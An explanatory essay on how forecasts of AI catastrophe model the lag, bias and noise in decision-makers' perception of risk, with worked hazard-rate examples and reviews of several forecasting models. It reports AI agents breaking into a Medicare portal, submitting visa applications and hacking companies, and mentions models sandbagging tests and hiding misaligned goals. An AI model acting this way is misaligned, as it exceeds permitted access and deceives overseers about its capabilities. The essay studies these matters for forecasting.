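# How forecasts model decision-makers' delayed and noisy view of AI risk

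## What is the difference between the risk AI poses and the risk decision-makers see?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate how likely AI is to cause harm on a very large scale, and by when. Such harm could be a mass-casualty attack that AI helped to plan, or AI systems that slip out of human control with no clear way to regain it. A forecaster can assume that nobody reacts as the danger grows, or can let companies slow down and governments step in once things look bad. The second kind of forecast needs two quantities. *True risk* is the actual chance per unit of time that AI causes a catastrophe, which nobody observes directly. *Perceived risk* is the level of risk that a given decision-maker believes in and acts on.

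The risk decision-makers see can differ greatly from the risk AI poses for a long time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Waiting for good evidence may leave people exposed, while acting early may lock in measures that don't work. To predict what a government will do, forecasters therefore have to model the evidence it has as well as the danger it faces.

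### From true risk to response

Several steps separate a danger from anything people do about it:

true risk → signal → perceived risk → decision → effect

A *signal* is anything observable that carries information about true risk, such as a test result, an incident or an expert's warning. The effect at the end of the chain changes true risk, so the chain is a loop.

One small real case has unusually good dates for most of these steps. On 19 June 2026, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) run by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces how the news spread, using emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament.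 OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, so the breach is a weak signal about catastrophe, but it shows how news of an AI incident can reach decision-makers.

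The signal can differ from the true risk because nobody has looked yet, as when traces of the June breach lay in OpenAI's records for up to 54 days. It can also differ because the measurement is wrong. Measurement error comes in two kinds, which need different remedies. *Noise* varies from one observation to the next and averages out over many. For example, a model may pass a test of dangerous abilities on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, but fifty runs will settle its pass rate. *Bias* persists in one direction, so a model that recognises the test and holds back will score too low in all fifty runs. Bengio and colleagues report that experimenters have observed such underperformance, which they call sandbagging.

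Before a signal can change perceived risk, someone has to report it, read it and understand what it means. OpenAI waited about four weeks to report its finding, and the email then went unread for almost 36 hours. Understanding it took longer. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the government's procedures suited malicious hacking but did not equip officials to recognise a novel incident of this kind, so its wider implications were not considered early on. Bias also affects perceived risk. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (2025), a work on emergency communication, borrows a formula from the risk-communication researcher Peter Sandman, in which perceived risk equals hazard (the facts about a threat) plus outrage (how the threat makes people feel). If a whole class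 of dangers consistently fails to worry people, or consistently frightens them, reading more news about it won't average out the error.

The *observation lag* is the time between a change in true risk and the matching change in perceived risk, and it includes both of these steps. The Prime Minister's office learned in September what an agent had done in June, but the lag in this case was probably longer than three months, because true risk changed when OpenAI began running agents capable of such a break-in, some time before the break-in itself.

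Decision-makers can perceive a risk accurately and still not act on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model of companies or states racing to build AI with general human-level ability. The model includes *warning shots*, which are harmful or alarming AI events, short of catastrophe, that could lead decision-makers to raise their estimate of risk. After a warning shot, the players do raise their estimates, but they keep racing because the winner takes nearly everything and holding back means losing. They change their choices only if the warning shot is severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by getting regulators to impose liability. This result depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption, but it shows how a forecaster could correctly predict how decision-makers perceive risk and still mispredict how they respond.

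The *implementation lag* is the time from a decision to act until the action reduces risk. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives AI developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. It became law in December 2025 but takes effect only at the start of 2027 (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). The months or years that legislators spend drafting and negotiating before they decide are part of neither lag, so a forecaster has to count that time separately or assume it is zero.

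### Companies, governments and the public

Decision-makers perceive the risk differently because they have different evidence. AI companies decide whether to train, release or withdraw a system. Governments decide whether to constrain the companies, and the public acts through votes, purchases and political pressure.

Companies see the most because they hold the test results and logs and, as Bengio and colleagues note, have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can use. Kwon and Casper explain that when a model is released, anyone can learn about it from sources such as user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny by rivals. These sources don't exist for a model used only by a company's own staff, so regulators learn what the company chooses to disclose. US nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data. *What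 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models.

AI developers can be the first to see a risk and still see it late. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, the leading companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September 2026. PM&C says that developers have the clearest view of their own models, but that even they don't know the full extent of the risks.

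Two incidents have dates for all three groups. One is the Medicare breach, which Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* after the Australian government made it public. The other involves Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how one of the company's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public web form. The department processed none of them.

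| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Visa applications (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June 2026 | one in May 2026, 19 in August |
| Company aware | by 12 August | late September |
| Government aware | 11 September | 8 October |
| Public aware | about 24 September | 9 October |

For the May application, the longest delay by far came before anyone at the company knew about the problem. In the Medicare case, that delay may account for more than half of the 14 weeks. The later delays varied widely. Anthropic told the government within weeks of finding the problem, and the public heard a day later. The White House reacted just as fast, announcing that such notifications were "not optional", but nobody can yet date the effect of that decision. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear.

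Sometimes the public learns of an AI incident only after a journalist asks about it. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Publication schedules can also delay disclosure. Anthropic publishes formal risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A finding that just misses one report can wait that long for the next, unless the company publishes it separately, as it did with the findings in that paper.

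Some of this delay makes reports more accurate. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach, and Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Findings from a completed investigation are less noisy than preliminary ones, but they arrive later. Reporting deadlines favour speed. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent, but these deadlines run from discovery and so don't shorten the weeks before it. Fischer and Presta also judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the legal definition of a reportable incident.

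### Hazard rates and doubling times

To put true and perceived risk into numbers, forecasters use a *hazard rate*: the chance per month of an event, given that it has not yet happened. If 1,000 light bulbs are still working on 1 March and one fails during the month, the hazard rate for March is 0.1%. The chance that an event happens at some point in $T$ months follows from the monthly hazards $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_T$:

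$$P(T) = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

A steady hazard of 0.1% a month comes to about 1.2% over a year and about 11% over ten years.

The hazard from AI may well change over time. Under *exponential growth*, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. A hazard with a doubling time of 7 months is eight times as high after 21 months. A three-month-old estimate would be as good as a fresh one if the hazard were steady, but if the hazard is growing, the old estimate is too low by an amount that depends on both the lag and the doubling time.

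### Giving people knowledge they do not have

Suppose a forecaster writes a simulation in which governments restrict AI development once the danger passes some threshold. The simulation already computes the true hazard each month, so the easiest rule to code compares that number with the threshold. But real officials never see the true hazard, and they can miss or underestimate it when logs go unread or models deliberately underperform in tests. The simulated officials respond in the same month the danger crosses the threshold. When risk is rising, they therefore act too early, and the forecast chance of catastrophe comes out too low.

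If a model assumes that officials see the true hazard, adding uncertainty to the forecast does not correct that assumption. A forecaster unsure how fast the hazard grows might run 10,000 simulations, each with a different growth rate, but the officials in each run would still know that run's hazard exactly. The simulations would therefore omit the officials' uncertainty, even though they include the forecaster's.

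The repair is to carry perceived risk as a separate variable, let signals drive it, and attach decisions to it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a model of safety testing on these lines. An AI system has a hidden danger level $y_t$ at time $t$, testers produce an estimate $\hat{y}$, and decision-makers set policy on the estimate. The bias is the average gap between the two:

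$$\text{Bias} = E[\hat{y} \mid y_t] - y_t$$

They say testing can fail through a large bias or through a long lag in noticing that a system has crossed a danger threshold. Their $y_t$ ranks how dangerous a system's abilities are, and their model leaves out the resulting harms, so $y_t$ is related to true risk as defined here but differs from it. Converting it to a hazard rate would take a further step.

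Treating perceived risk as equal to true risk is reasonable if lags are short compared with the doubling time and bias is small, because a separate variable for perceived risk then adds little. People can also anticipate risk. Experts warn of dangers before they arrive, and PM&C says of incidents like the Medicare breach that they "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". Anyone who had heeded those warnings would have seen the risk before the incidents happened, and an alarmed public can overestimate it. A separate variable lets a model represent prompt, late or excessive alarm instead of assuming that perceived risk matches true risk.

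### An invented example

A simple example makes the later arithmetic concrete. All its numbers are invented, and none is an estimate of real AI risk.

- The true hazard doubles every 7 months, or every 4 months in a faster case.
- Decision-makers act when perceived hazard reaches 0.1% a month. This is a *trigger*, a rule that starts a response once an observed quantity passes a set threshold.
- Action takes 6 months to work.

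If month 0 is the month in which the true hazard itself reaches 0.1%, then until any action works the hazard in month $t$ is

$$h(t) = 0.1\% \times 2^{t/7}$$

with 4 in place of 7 in the faster case. The hazard grows about 3.3-fold a year at the slower pace and eightfold at the faster one. Decision-makers with perfect sight would act at month 0, and even then the hazard would be at about 0.18%, or 0.28% in the faster case, by the time their action worked. Any observation lag comes on top of that. The example treats decision-makers as one body with one view that never hesitates once the threshold is passed, which flatters real institutions.

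The growth rate is the easiest assumption to misread, because measured AI capability has also grown roughly exponentially. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete went from under 10 minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. Task length therefore at least tripled, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months or faster. This is close to the invented 7-month doubling time for hazard but doesn't support it, because hazard need not grow at the same rate as measured capability. Hazard also depends on safeguards, on how many systems are running and what they can reach, and on whether anyone wants to misuse them. If capability doubled every 7 months, hazard would double every 3.5 months if it rose with the square of capability, and every 14 months if it rose with the square root. Hazard might also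 stay near zero until systems could complete every step of some catastrophic plan, and then jump.

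## Do current AI forecasts model what decision-makers see?

Most current AI forecasts don't model what decision-makers see. Some prominent forecasts leave out any response to danger, and others script a response or give it a fixed probability. In a few, people respond to the true risk. Very few model decision-makers' perception of the risk separately, so that it can be late or wrong.

To do that, a forecast needs an *observation equation*, which states how perceived risk arises from true risk. A bare-bones version is

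$$\hat h(t) = b \times h(t-L) \times e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

where $h$ is the true hazard, $\hat h$ is the perceived hazard, and $L$ is the observation lag. The bias $b$ would be 0.5 if people always saw half the danger, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. Perfect sight is the special case with $L = 0$, $b = 1$ and no noise. Real perception surely has more structure, but this is enough to show what each forecast leaves out.

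### Forecasts without a response

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is from the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It estimates when AI will reach certain levels of ability, based on computing power, algorithms and the automation of AI research. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the model forecasts ability rather than danger, it doesn't include how governments perceive AI risk.

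That is fine if readers understand that the dates assume nobody intervenes. Users can also impose a policy on the model. The AI Futures Project did this for *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), running the model with limits on research compute that began at various times. But the team chose those start dates by hand, and nothing in the model triggered government action.

Forecasters' own views have changed a lot. Kokotajlo (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months to April 2026. One reason was a new estimate that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5. If people who follow the data this closely can change their estimates by more than a year in one quarter, officials' perceptions are unlikely to be steadier.

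The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* deliberately excludes UK government intervention from its five scenarios, because officials are meant to test policies against them. Including it would mix the policy being tested with the conditions it is tested against.

### Responses written in by hand

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, has two endings, a race and a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The AI Futures Project chose when decision-makers in the scenario become cautious and how cautious they become.

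The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is explicitly a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its main scenario, Plan A, the US and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how demand for a deal grows in the story as startling AI systems appear and people worry about their jobs. The scenario therefore contains signals, but the project chose them to lead to a deal. A commenter on the project's announcement objected that political leaders in the scenario seem to have adopted the AI safety community's view by 2028, "maybe because facts on the ground forced them to". That seems to describe the scenario accurately, though a plan has to assume that somebody wants to carry it out.

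According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. The 5–20% estimate has to account for whether leaders notice the danger in time and whether they can then strike a deal. No equation connects the estimate to events, so someone would have to revise it by judgement after a warning shot.

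A fixed probability of a deal can also mislead when danger is easier to see in some futures than in others. In an invented example, danger is visible in half of all futures and hidden in the rest, and leaders reach a deal in 80% of the visible cases and 20% of the hidden ones. With a deal, the chance of catastrophe is 15% in both. Without one, it is 40% where danger is visible and 80% where it is hidden. The overall chance of catastrophe is 43.5%. A forecaster who used only the averages, a 50% chance of a deal and a 60% risk without one, would get 37.5%. This estimate is too low because it ignores that deals are less likely when danger is hidden, which is when they would reduce the risk most. If the chances of a deal are only 20% and 5%, the gap shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points, so this matters less for forecasters who think a deal is unlikely.

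Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect such hidden cases. In the interview, he argues that capable AI agents with the wrong goals might hide those goals until they no longer needed to, and that developers lack a fast, reliable way to find such failures. He gives this as a reason why making AI safe could take years. His argument also concerns the observation lag, but *AI 2040*'s probabilities don't treat that lag as a separate quantity.

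### A cap on assessed risk

*How to pace the US frontier* comes closer to modelling perception. One of its proposals is a legal cap on the risk each AI company may create. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the company's risk over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit.

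The worked example starts at the Automated Coder. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to reach the top-expert level, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. Under the cap, which the authors call a safety-case regime, that chance falls to around 40%. The AI Futures Project says this allows each of three companies an average risk of roughly 1% a month. The figures fit together if the period lasts about 17 months:

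$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 17} \approx 40\%$$

The paper gives these numbers as examples and describes both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain.

The example discusses assessors' errors but leaves them out of its calculation. The paper acknowledges "relying on the third parties to be accurate" and predicts that companies will press assessors to find their AI safe. It also calls for contingency plans in case a training run produces a more capable system than expected. The calculation has no error term, so it treats a company assessed at 1% a month as if its true risk were 1% a month.

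Averaging the assessors' estimates would not remove a bias they all share. Suppose, for illustration, that every assessor estimates the risk at half its true level. Companies that appear to pose a 1% risk a month would actually pose 2%, and the chance of catastrophe over the same 17 months would be about 64%, which would eliminate most of the cap's benefit. Noise can also do harm, even if it averages zero, because the cap lets through the companies whose risk the assessors happened to underestimate.

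Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post raised another problem. The only demonstrated case of employee-level access is the access Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, and Anthropic can revoke it. Companies could cooperate while findings are harmless and withdraw once an audit threatened to delay training. Decision-makers would then lose audit findings just as the risk rose, so their information would be most out of date when they needed it most. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical risk estimates, so assessors have yet to produce the quantity that the government would cap.

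### How later models use the 75% and 40%

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built several models on this example. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sets its model's parameters to match the two percentages. The 75% determines the overall size of the hazard, and the 40% determines how much safety research reduces it. To match the 40%, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. Getting from 75% to 40% this way requires each month of safety research to remove about 8.3% of all later hazard.

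This step removes the assessors from the model but keeps any optimism about their accuracy. If assessors' mistakes meant that the regime achieved only 50% (an invented figure), the same equation would give safety research a monthly effect of about 5.8%. An error in perceiving risk would then appear in the model as a difference in how well safety research works. Gan presents the targets as illustrative judgements, not estimates.

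Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same figures to ask whether a government can promise both a limit on monthly hazard and a limit on delay. The uncertainty in this paper is about how productive safety research is. Gan handles it with a worst-case bound, so a promise counts only if it holds at every productivity that the government can't rule out. With slightly simplified notation, the hazard is

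$$h = [\,u(F) + v(F) \times \text{pace}\,] \times e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is AI capability, $u$ is the danger of running systems at that level, $v$ is the danger of each further step, and $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge. When the hazard reaches the ceiling $c$, a rule slows development to

$$\text{pace} = \frac{c\,e^{S} - u(F)}{v(F)}$$

To apply this rule, somebody has to know $S$ every month, but $S$ depends on productivity, which the government supposedly doesn't know. The government is therefore unsure how research will turn out but sees the current hazard exactly. Gan calls the measurement of hazard "idealized" in the conclusion.

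Another policy in the paper needs no monthly reading. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development schedule a year late. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The government must still know in advance how dangerous each level of capability is. If the true hazard were twice what the government believed, the company would need about 15% more safety knowledge by the end, and the minimum productivity would rise to about 0.79, so the policy would work only if the government had left a margin for that error.

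Beliefs about the hazard differ by much more than a factor of two. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. Over the same period, a 75% risk implies 27 times the hazard of a 5% risk. Some of the variation arises because the questions don't all cover the same period or outcome. Gan finds that the minimum productivity stays the same at the lower figures, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion to the hazard. A government that fixed its cap at 1% a month would still have to decide which estimate of the hazard to believe.

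Acting on a correct reading of the hazard can still increase global risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a ceiling on the leading country's true hazard lowers the risk from its own AI from 75% to 65%. But if a rival country keeps racing, the rival catches up at a dangerous stage, and the global risk rises from 80% to 97%.

### Perceived stakes in *Agreements Have a Clock*

The main model in that paper has two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Either could secretly resume, and monitoring would catch it at some average rate per month. Detection is useful only if the other country still has time to respond. That time starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause, because growing compute would let a country that cheats advance faster. Deterrence then takes more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

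This model includes delayed observation, but the countries observe each other's cheating rather than AI risk. Gan assumes there are no false alarms. Lags end the agreement much sooner. It ends at month 14.8 with a one-month implementation lag and at month 10.9 with a two-month lag.

Gan holds governments' perceptions of the danger fixed. The stakes "as governments perceive them" are a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. The scenario's own figures are more extreme, at 2.3% for a full 36-month pause and 80% for a race. When Gan substitutes them, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race is so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join in, so its threat to respond is not credible. In this example, governments that saw the scenario's risks accurately would find it harder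 to keep an agreement. Gan invented the payoffs, and the dates depend on them, but the comparison shows that replacing perceived risk with true risk can change a model's result.

The governments in Gan's model never update their beliefs, so the model includes perceived risk but no observation equation, which would link actual risk to what governments see. Bova and colleagues' model of safety testing includes such an equation. Two other models also represent perceived risk separately from actual risk. In the one from AI Safety Camp, perceived risk lags behind actual risk, and the one from EleutherAI covers warnings from tests and reports.

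| Work | What caution depends on | Where an observation equation would enter |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, *AI Scenarios 2030* | nothing, for UK policy | in any policy that officials test |
| AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model* | nothing, or a start date set by hand | between the danger of AI, which the model would first need, and limits on compute |
| *AI 2027* | the writers' choice | where the race and slowdown endings split |
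| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | the writers' choice, with a 5–20% probability | in the chance of a deal each year |
| AI Futures Project, worked example | assessed risk, treated as true risk | between a company's true hazard and the assessors' average |
| Gan, *Risk Ceilings* | true hazard | in the rule that sets the pace of development |
| Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* | fixed perceived risks | in the probabilities that governments use at each review |
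| Bova and colleagues | testers' estimate | already present |

### Is it reasonable to leave perception out?

The best defence of leaving out decision-makers' delayed and noisy view is that there are few data. Modelling a lag, a bias and a noise level for each of companies, governments and the public takes nine parameters, and only a handful of incidents have dates for all three groups. With that much freedom, a forecaster could get almost any result and make it look more precise than it is. Capability forecasters, by contrast, can check their forecasts against a regular series of test results. A simpler model also makes it easier to see which assumption produced the answer. And *AI 2040* was never meant to predict what leaders will notice. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

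A model in which people respond to the true risk implicitly sets the lag and the noise to zero and the bias factor to one. Scarce data don't make these values more likely than others, and zero noise is the least plausible of them. Zero lag is more defensible, since experts sometimes see a danger coming, though it is still an assumption. Forecasts that include no response are at the opposite extreme, equivalent to assuming an infinite lag.

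This reply is weaker against the *AI Futures Model*, which forecasts capability and can leave the response to its users. It is strongest against the worked example, where the fall from 75% to 40% depends on assessors being right. A forecaster could start by adding one parameter to that example, such as a bias shared by all assessors, and reporting the result for several values. If assessors all estimate half the true risk, the result is 64% instead of 40%, and calculating this requires no data on real assessors.

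## How far does perceived risk fall behind when danger grows quickly?

Perceived risk can fall well behind true risk even if decision-makers are unbiased and their evidence has no noise, because the danger has grown since the evidence was gathered. Forecasters can model this lag with a fixed delay or with a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates and drains like water in a tank. The two methods produce very different results when the lag is long and the danger grows quickly.

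### A fixed delay

Under a fixed delay, decision-makers see the true hazard exactly as it was $T$ months ago. Suppose the hazard grows continuously at rate $g$ per month, where $g$ is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time. Perceived hazard is then

$$\hat h(t) = h(t-T) = h(t)\,e^{-gT}$$

With a 12-month delay and the invented 7-month doubling time from earlier (a growth rate of about 0.099 a month), decision-makers see 30% of the true hazard. If the hazard doubles every 4 months, it doubles three times during the delay, so they see 12.5% of it. In both cases, the hazard they see crosses any threshold exactly 12 months after the true hazard does.

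### A stock of perceived risk

A stock of perceived risk rises gradually towards the truth. Decision-makers close the gap between their belief and the true hazard at a rate of $1/T$ per month:

$$\frac{d\hat h}{dt} = \frac{h - \hat h}{T}$$

If true risk jumps once and then stays put, perceived risk covers 63% of the jump after $T$ months and 95% after $3T$. If true risk keeps growing, perceived risk never catches up. To find where it settles, suppose that it becomes a constant share $c$ of the true hazard. It then also grows at rate $g$, so the left side of the equation equals $gch$, while the right side equals $(1-c)h/T$. Solving for $c$ gives

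$$\hat h = \frac{h}{1+gT}$$

The management scholar John Sterman derives the same formula in *Expectation Formation in Behavioral Simulation Models* (1986). The formula applies once growth has gone on for some time. If a flat hazard suddenly began doubling every 7 months, a 12-month stock would hold 52% of the true value after a year, and that share would keep falling toward 46%.

Perceived hazard reaches a threshold when true hazard is already $1+gT$ times as high. Decision-makers are therefore late by

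$$\frac{\ln(1+gT)}{g}$$

months. The lags and doubling times in this table are invented.

| Lag $T$ | Doubling time | $gT$ | Share seen, fixed delay | Share seen, stock | Stock crosses threshold late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 0.30 | 74% | 77% | 2.6 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 0.52 | 59% | 66% | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 1.19 | 30% | 46% | 7.9 months |
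| 12 months | 4 months | 2.08 | 12.5% | 32% | 6.5 months |

In the running example with 7-month doubling, the hazard reached 0.18% a month by the time action worked, even with perfect sight. It reached 0.40% with a 12-month stock and 0.59% with a 12-month fixed delay. With 4-month doubling, it reached 0.28% with perfect sight, 0.87% with the stock and 2.3% with the fixed delay.

The stock falls less far behind because it is a weighted average of all past values, with the newest weighted most. The average age of the information is 12 months in both models, but when a hazard is growing, the newest values are also the largest, so they pull the average up.

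Real news usually passes through several steps, which puts it somewhere between the two models. Andò, De Reggi and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory*, studied a family of lags that includes chains of several stocks, each feeding the next. Applied to a growing hazard, their formula says that $n$ equal stages with a total average lag of $T$ pass on a share of

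$$\left(1+\frac{gT}{n}\right)^{-n}$$

When danger doubles every 7 months, two 6-month stages of delay leave perceived risk at 39% of actual risk. Splitting the same 12 months into more stages lowers that share towards 30%, the figure for a fixed delay. News of the Medicare breach went through several such stages, so a single-stage model would probably overstate how much of the risk the government perceived.

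### Why growth matters as much as delay

The share of the danger that decision-makers see depends only on the product $gT$, which is 0.69 times the number of doublings during the lag. A 12-month lag matters little for a hazard that doubles every ten years, because decision-makers still see 93% of it. If an agency cut its lag from 12 months to 6 while the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4, it would see the same share of the danger as before.

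Kokotajlo shortened his estimated doubling time for coding tasks from 5.5 months to 4. If hazard grew at the same pace, this revision would cut the share of it that decision-makers see through a 12-month stock from 40% to 32%, with no change in how they gathered news.

Measuring lateness in months can hide how far perceived risk falls behind when hazard grows quickly. A 12-month stock crosses the threshold 7.9 months late when hazard doubles every 7 months and 6.5 months late when it doubles every 4. However, true hazard at the crossing is 3.1 times the threshold in the faster case, compared with 2.2 times in the slower one.

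Both models also assume that perceived risk would eventually match actual risk if actual risk stopped changing. *Perception is more than time delays*, a conference abstract on system dynamics, disputes this, citing psychologists' findings of biases that can keep perception from ever reaching the truth. A forecaster can add such a bias by multiplying perceived risk by the factor $b$ from the observation equation. If decision-makers always register half of what reaches them, then with a 12-month stock they perceive 23% of a hazard that doubles every 7 months. Halving perceived risk adds exactly one doubling time to the delay, so they cross the threshold 14.9 months late.

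### Allowing for the lag

Officials who know that their information is old can correct for it. If perceived hazard is modeled as a stock, they would multiply it by $1+gT$. Sterman's model of energy forecasters includes this correction. But the correction requires a good estimate of growth. If officials believed that the hazard was growing at half its true rate, the correction would raise their perceived hazard from 46% to only 73% of the true hazard.

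Sterman's evidence on how well people estimate growth is mixed. Economists in a long-running US survey consistently underpredicted inflation as it accelerated in the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasts of US energy use in 2000 also implied roughly straight-line growth, even though forecasters had extrapolated exponentially for nearer dates. But the exponential forecasts proved far too high when growth slowed. Some made as late as 1974 put energy use in 1985 near 130 quadrillion British thermal units, and the actual figure was below 74. Officials who kept multiplying by $1+gT$ after AI hazard had levelled off would likewise end up estimating the risk at 2.2 times its true level in the case with 7-month doubling.

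Shortening the lag also has a drawback, because some of it comes from sensible averaging that filters out noise. US inflation varied so much from month to month between 1947 and 1986 that its standard deviation exceeded its mean. According to Sterman, exponential smoothing with a 12-month time constant removes 97% of such monthly noise, but after a year it reflects only 63% of a real change.

### The AI Safety Camp model

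*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (June 2026), by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues at the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes a simulation of AI governance built from stocks, flows and feedback loops in three layers. The Reality layer contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. It feeds the Perception layer, which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception feeds the Response layer, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape regulation. Regulation then slows development in the Reality layer.

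The team argues that concern about danger weakens and slows at every step on its way to regulation. Expert alarm may fade if researchers become defeatist or whistleblowers lack protection. Later, companies lobby against a pause, voluntary commitments make laws seem less necessary, and the industry can redefine "safety" to mean low-stakes problems. These losses compound, so if each of four steps passed on 80% (an invented figure) of the concern it received, 41% would reach the end. Unlike a delay, these losses would remain after the danger stopped growing.

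Concern can also grow before governments act. The public might overreact to an incident, or react to what it implies about the future, and political leaders might go further than voters demand. WillPetillo and colleagues consider this amplification even more important than cutting delays. They also think that modest-looking transparency laws could matter a lot if they help governments respond faster.

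A smaller model by the same team asks when a limit can stop something that feeds on itself. It has a capacity that grows and a limiter that strengthens in response to the gap between them. The outcome depends on the ratio of two rates: how fast the gap turns into extra limits, and how fast capacity accelerates. Below a ratio of 1, capacity keeps growing exponentially. At exactly 1 it grows in a straight line, and above 1 it levels off. The team describes this in words, but a simple pair of equations behaves the same way:

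$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a(C-L), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = k(C-L)$$

Here $C$ is capacity, $L$ is the limiter, and $a$ and $k$ are the two rates. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap grows at rate $a-k$, so it shrinks only if $k$ is larger than $a$.

The limiter in these equations is a stock that closes a gap with lag $T = 1/k$, so growth stops only if $aT < 1$. This is the same product of growth rate and lag as before, but $T$ now includes the time to respond as well as the time to notice. Suppose capacity would double every 7 months without limits and the limiter starts at zero. With a 6-month lag, capacity levels off at 2.5 times its starting value, and with a 9-month lag at 9.2 times. With a 12-month lag it never levels off, but the gap between capacity and the limiter doubles only every 44 months. Even a limiter too slow to stop growth would therefore slow it considerably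 in this model.

The full model treats incidents less realistically, replacing unpredictable headline events with a smooth "incident rate", roughly the expected number of events. Public grievance therefore builds steadily in the simulation. But if major incidents struck at random three times a year on average, about one year in twenty would have none, and people might relax even though the danger had not changed.

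WillPetillo and colleagues anticipate the objection that putting numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. They reply that having to calculate with assumptions they had never examined made them uncomfortable with those assumptions and more aware of what they didn't know. They value the diagram of causes more than the simulated curves, which they use mainly as a consistency check.

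That is a fair defence of building the model, but it limits what anyone can conclude from its output. When a simulation gave an implausible result, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. A plausible result is therefore weak evidence, because the team's sense of plausibility helped produce it. The team also hasn't yet varied the parameters systematically to see which results still hold.

### A forecasting test from COVID-19

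Epidemiologists have tested a stock of perceived risk much more thoroughly. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, built a model of COVID-19 deaths called SEIRb. It divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious, or removed by recovery or death. The "b" stands for behaviour, which changes how fast the disease spreads:

$$\beta = \frac{\beta_0\, w}{(1+\alpha f')^{\gamma}}$$

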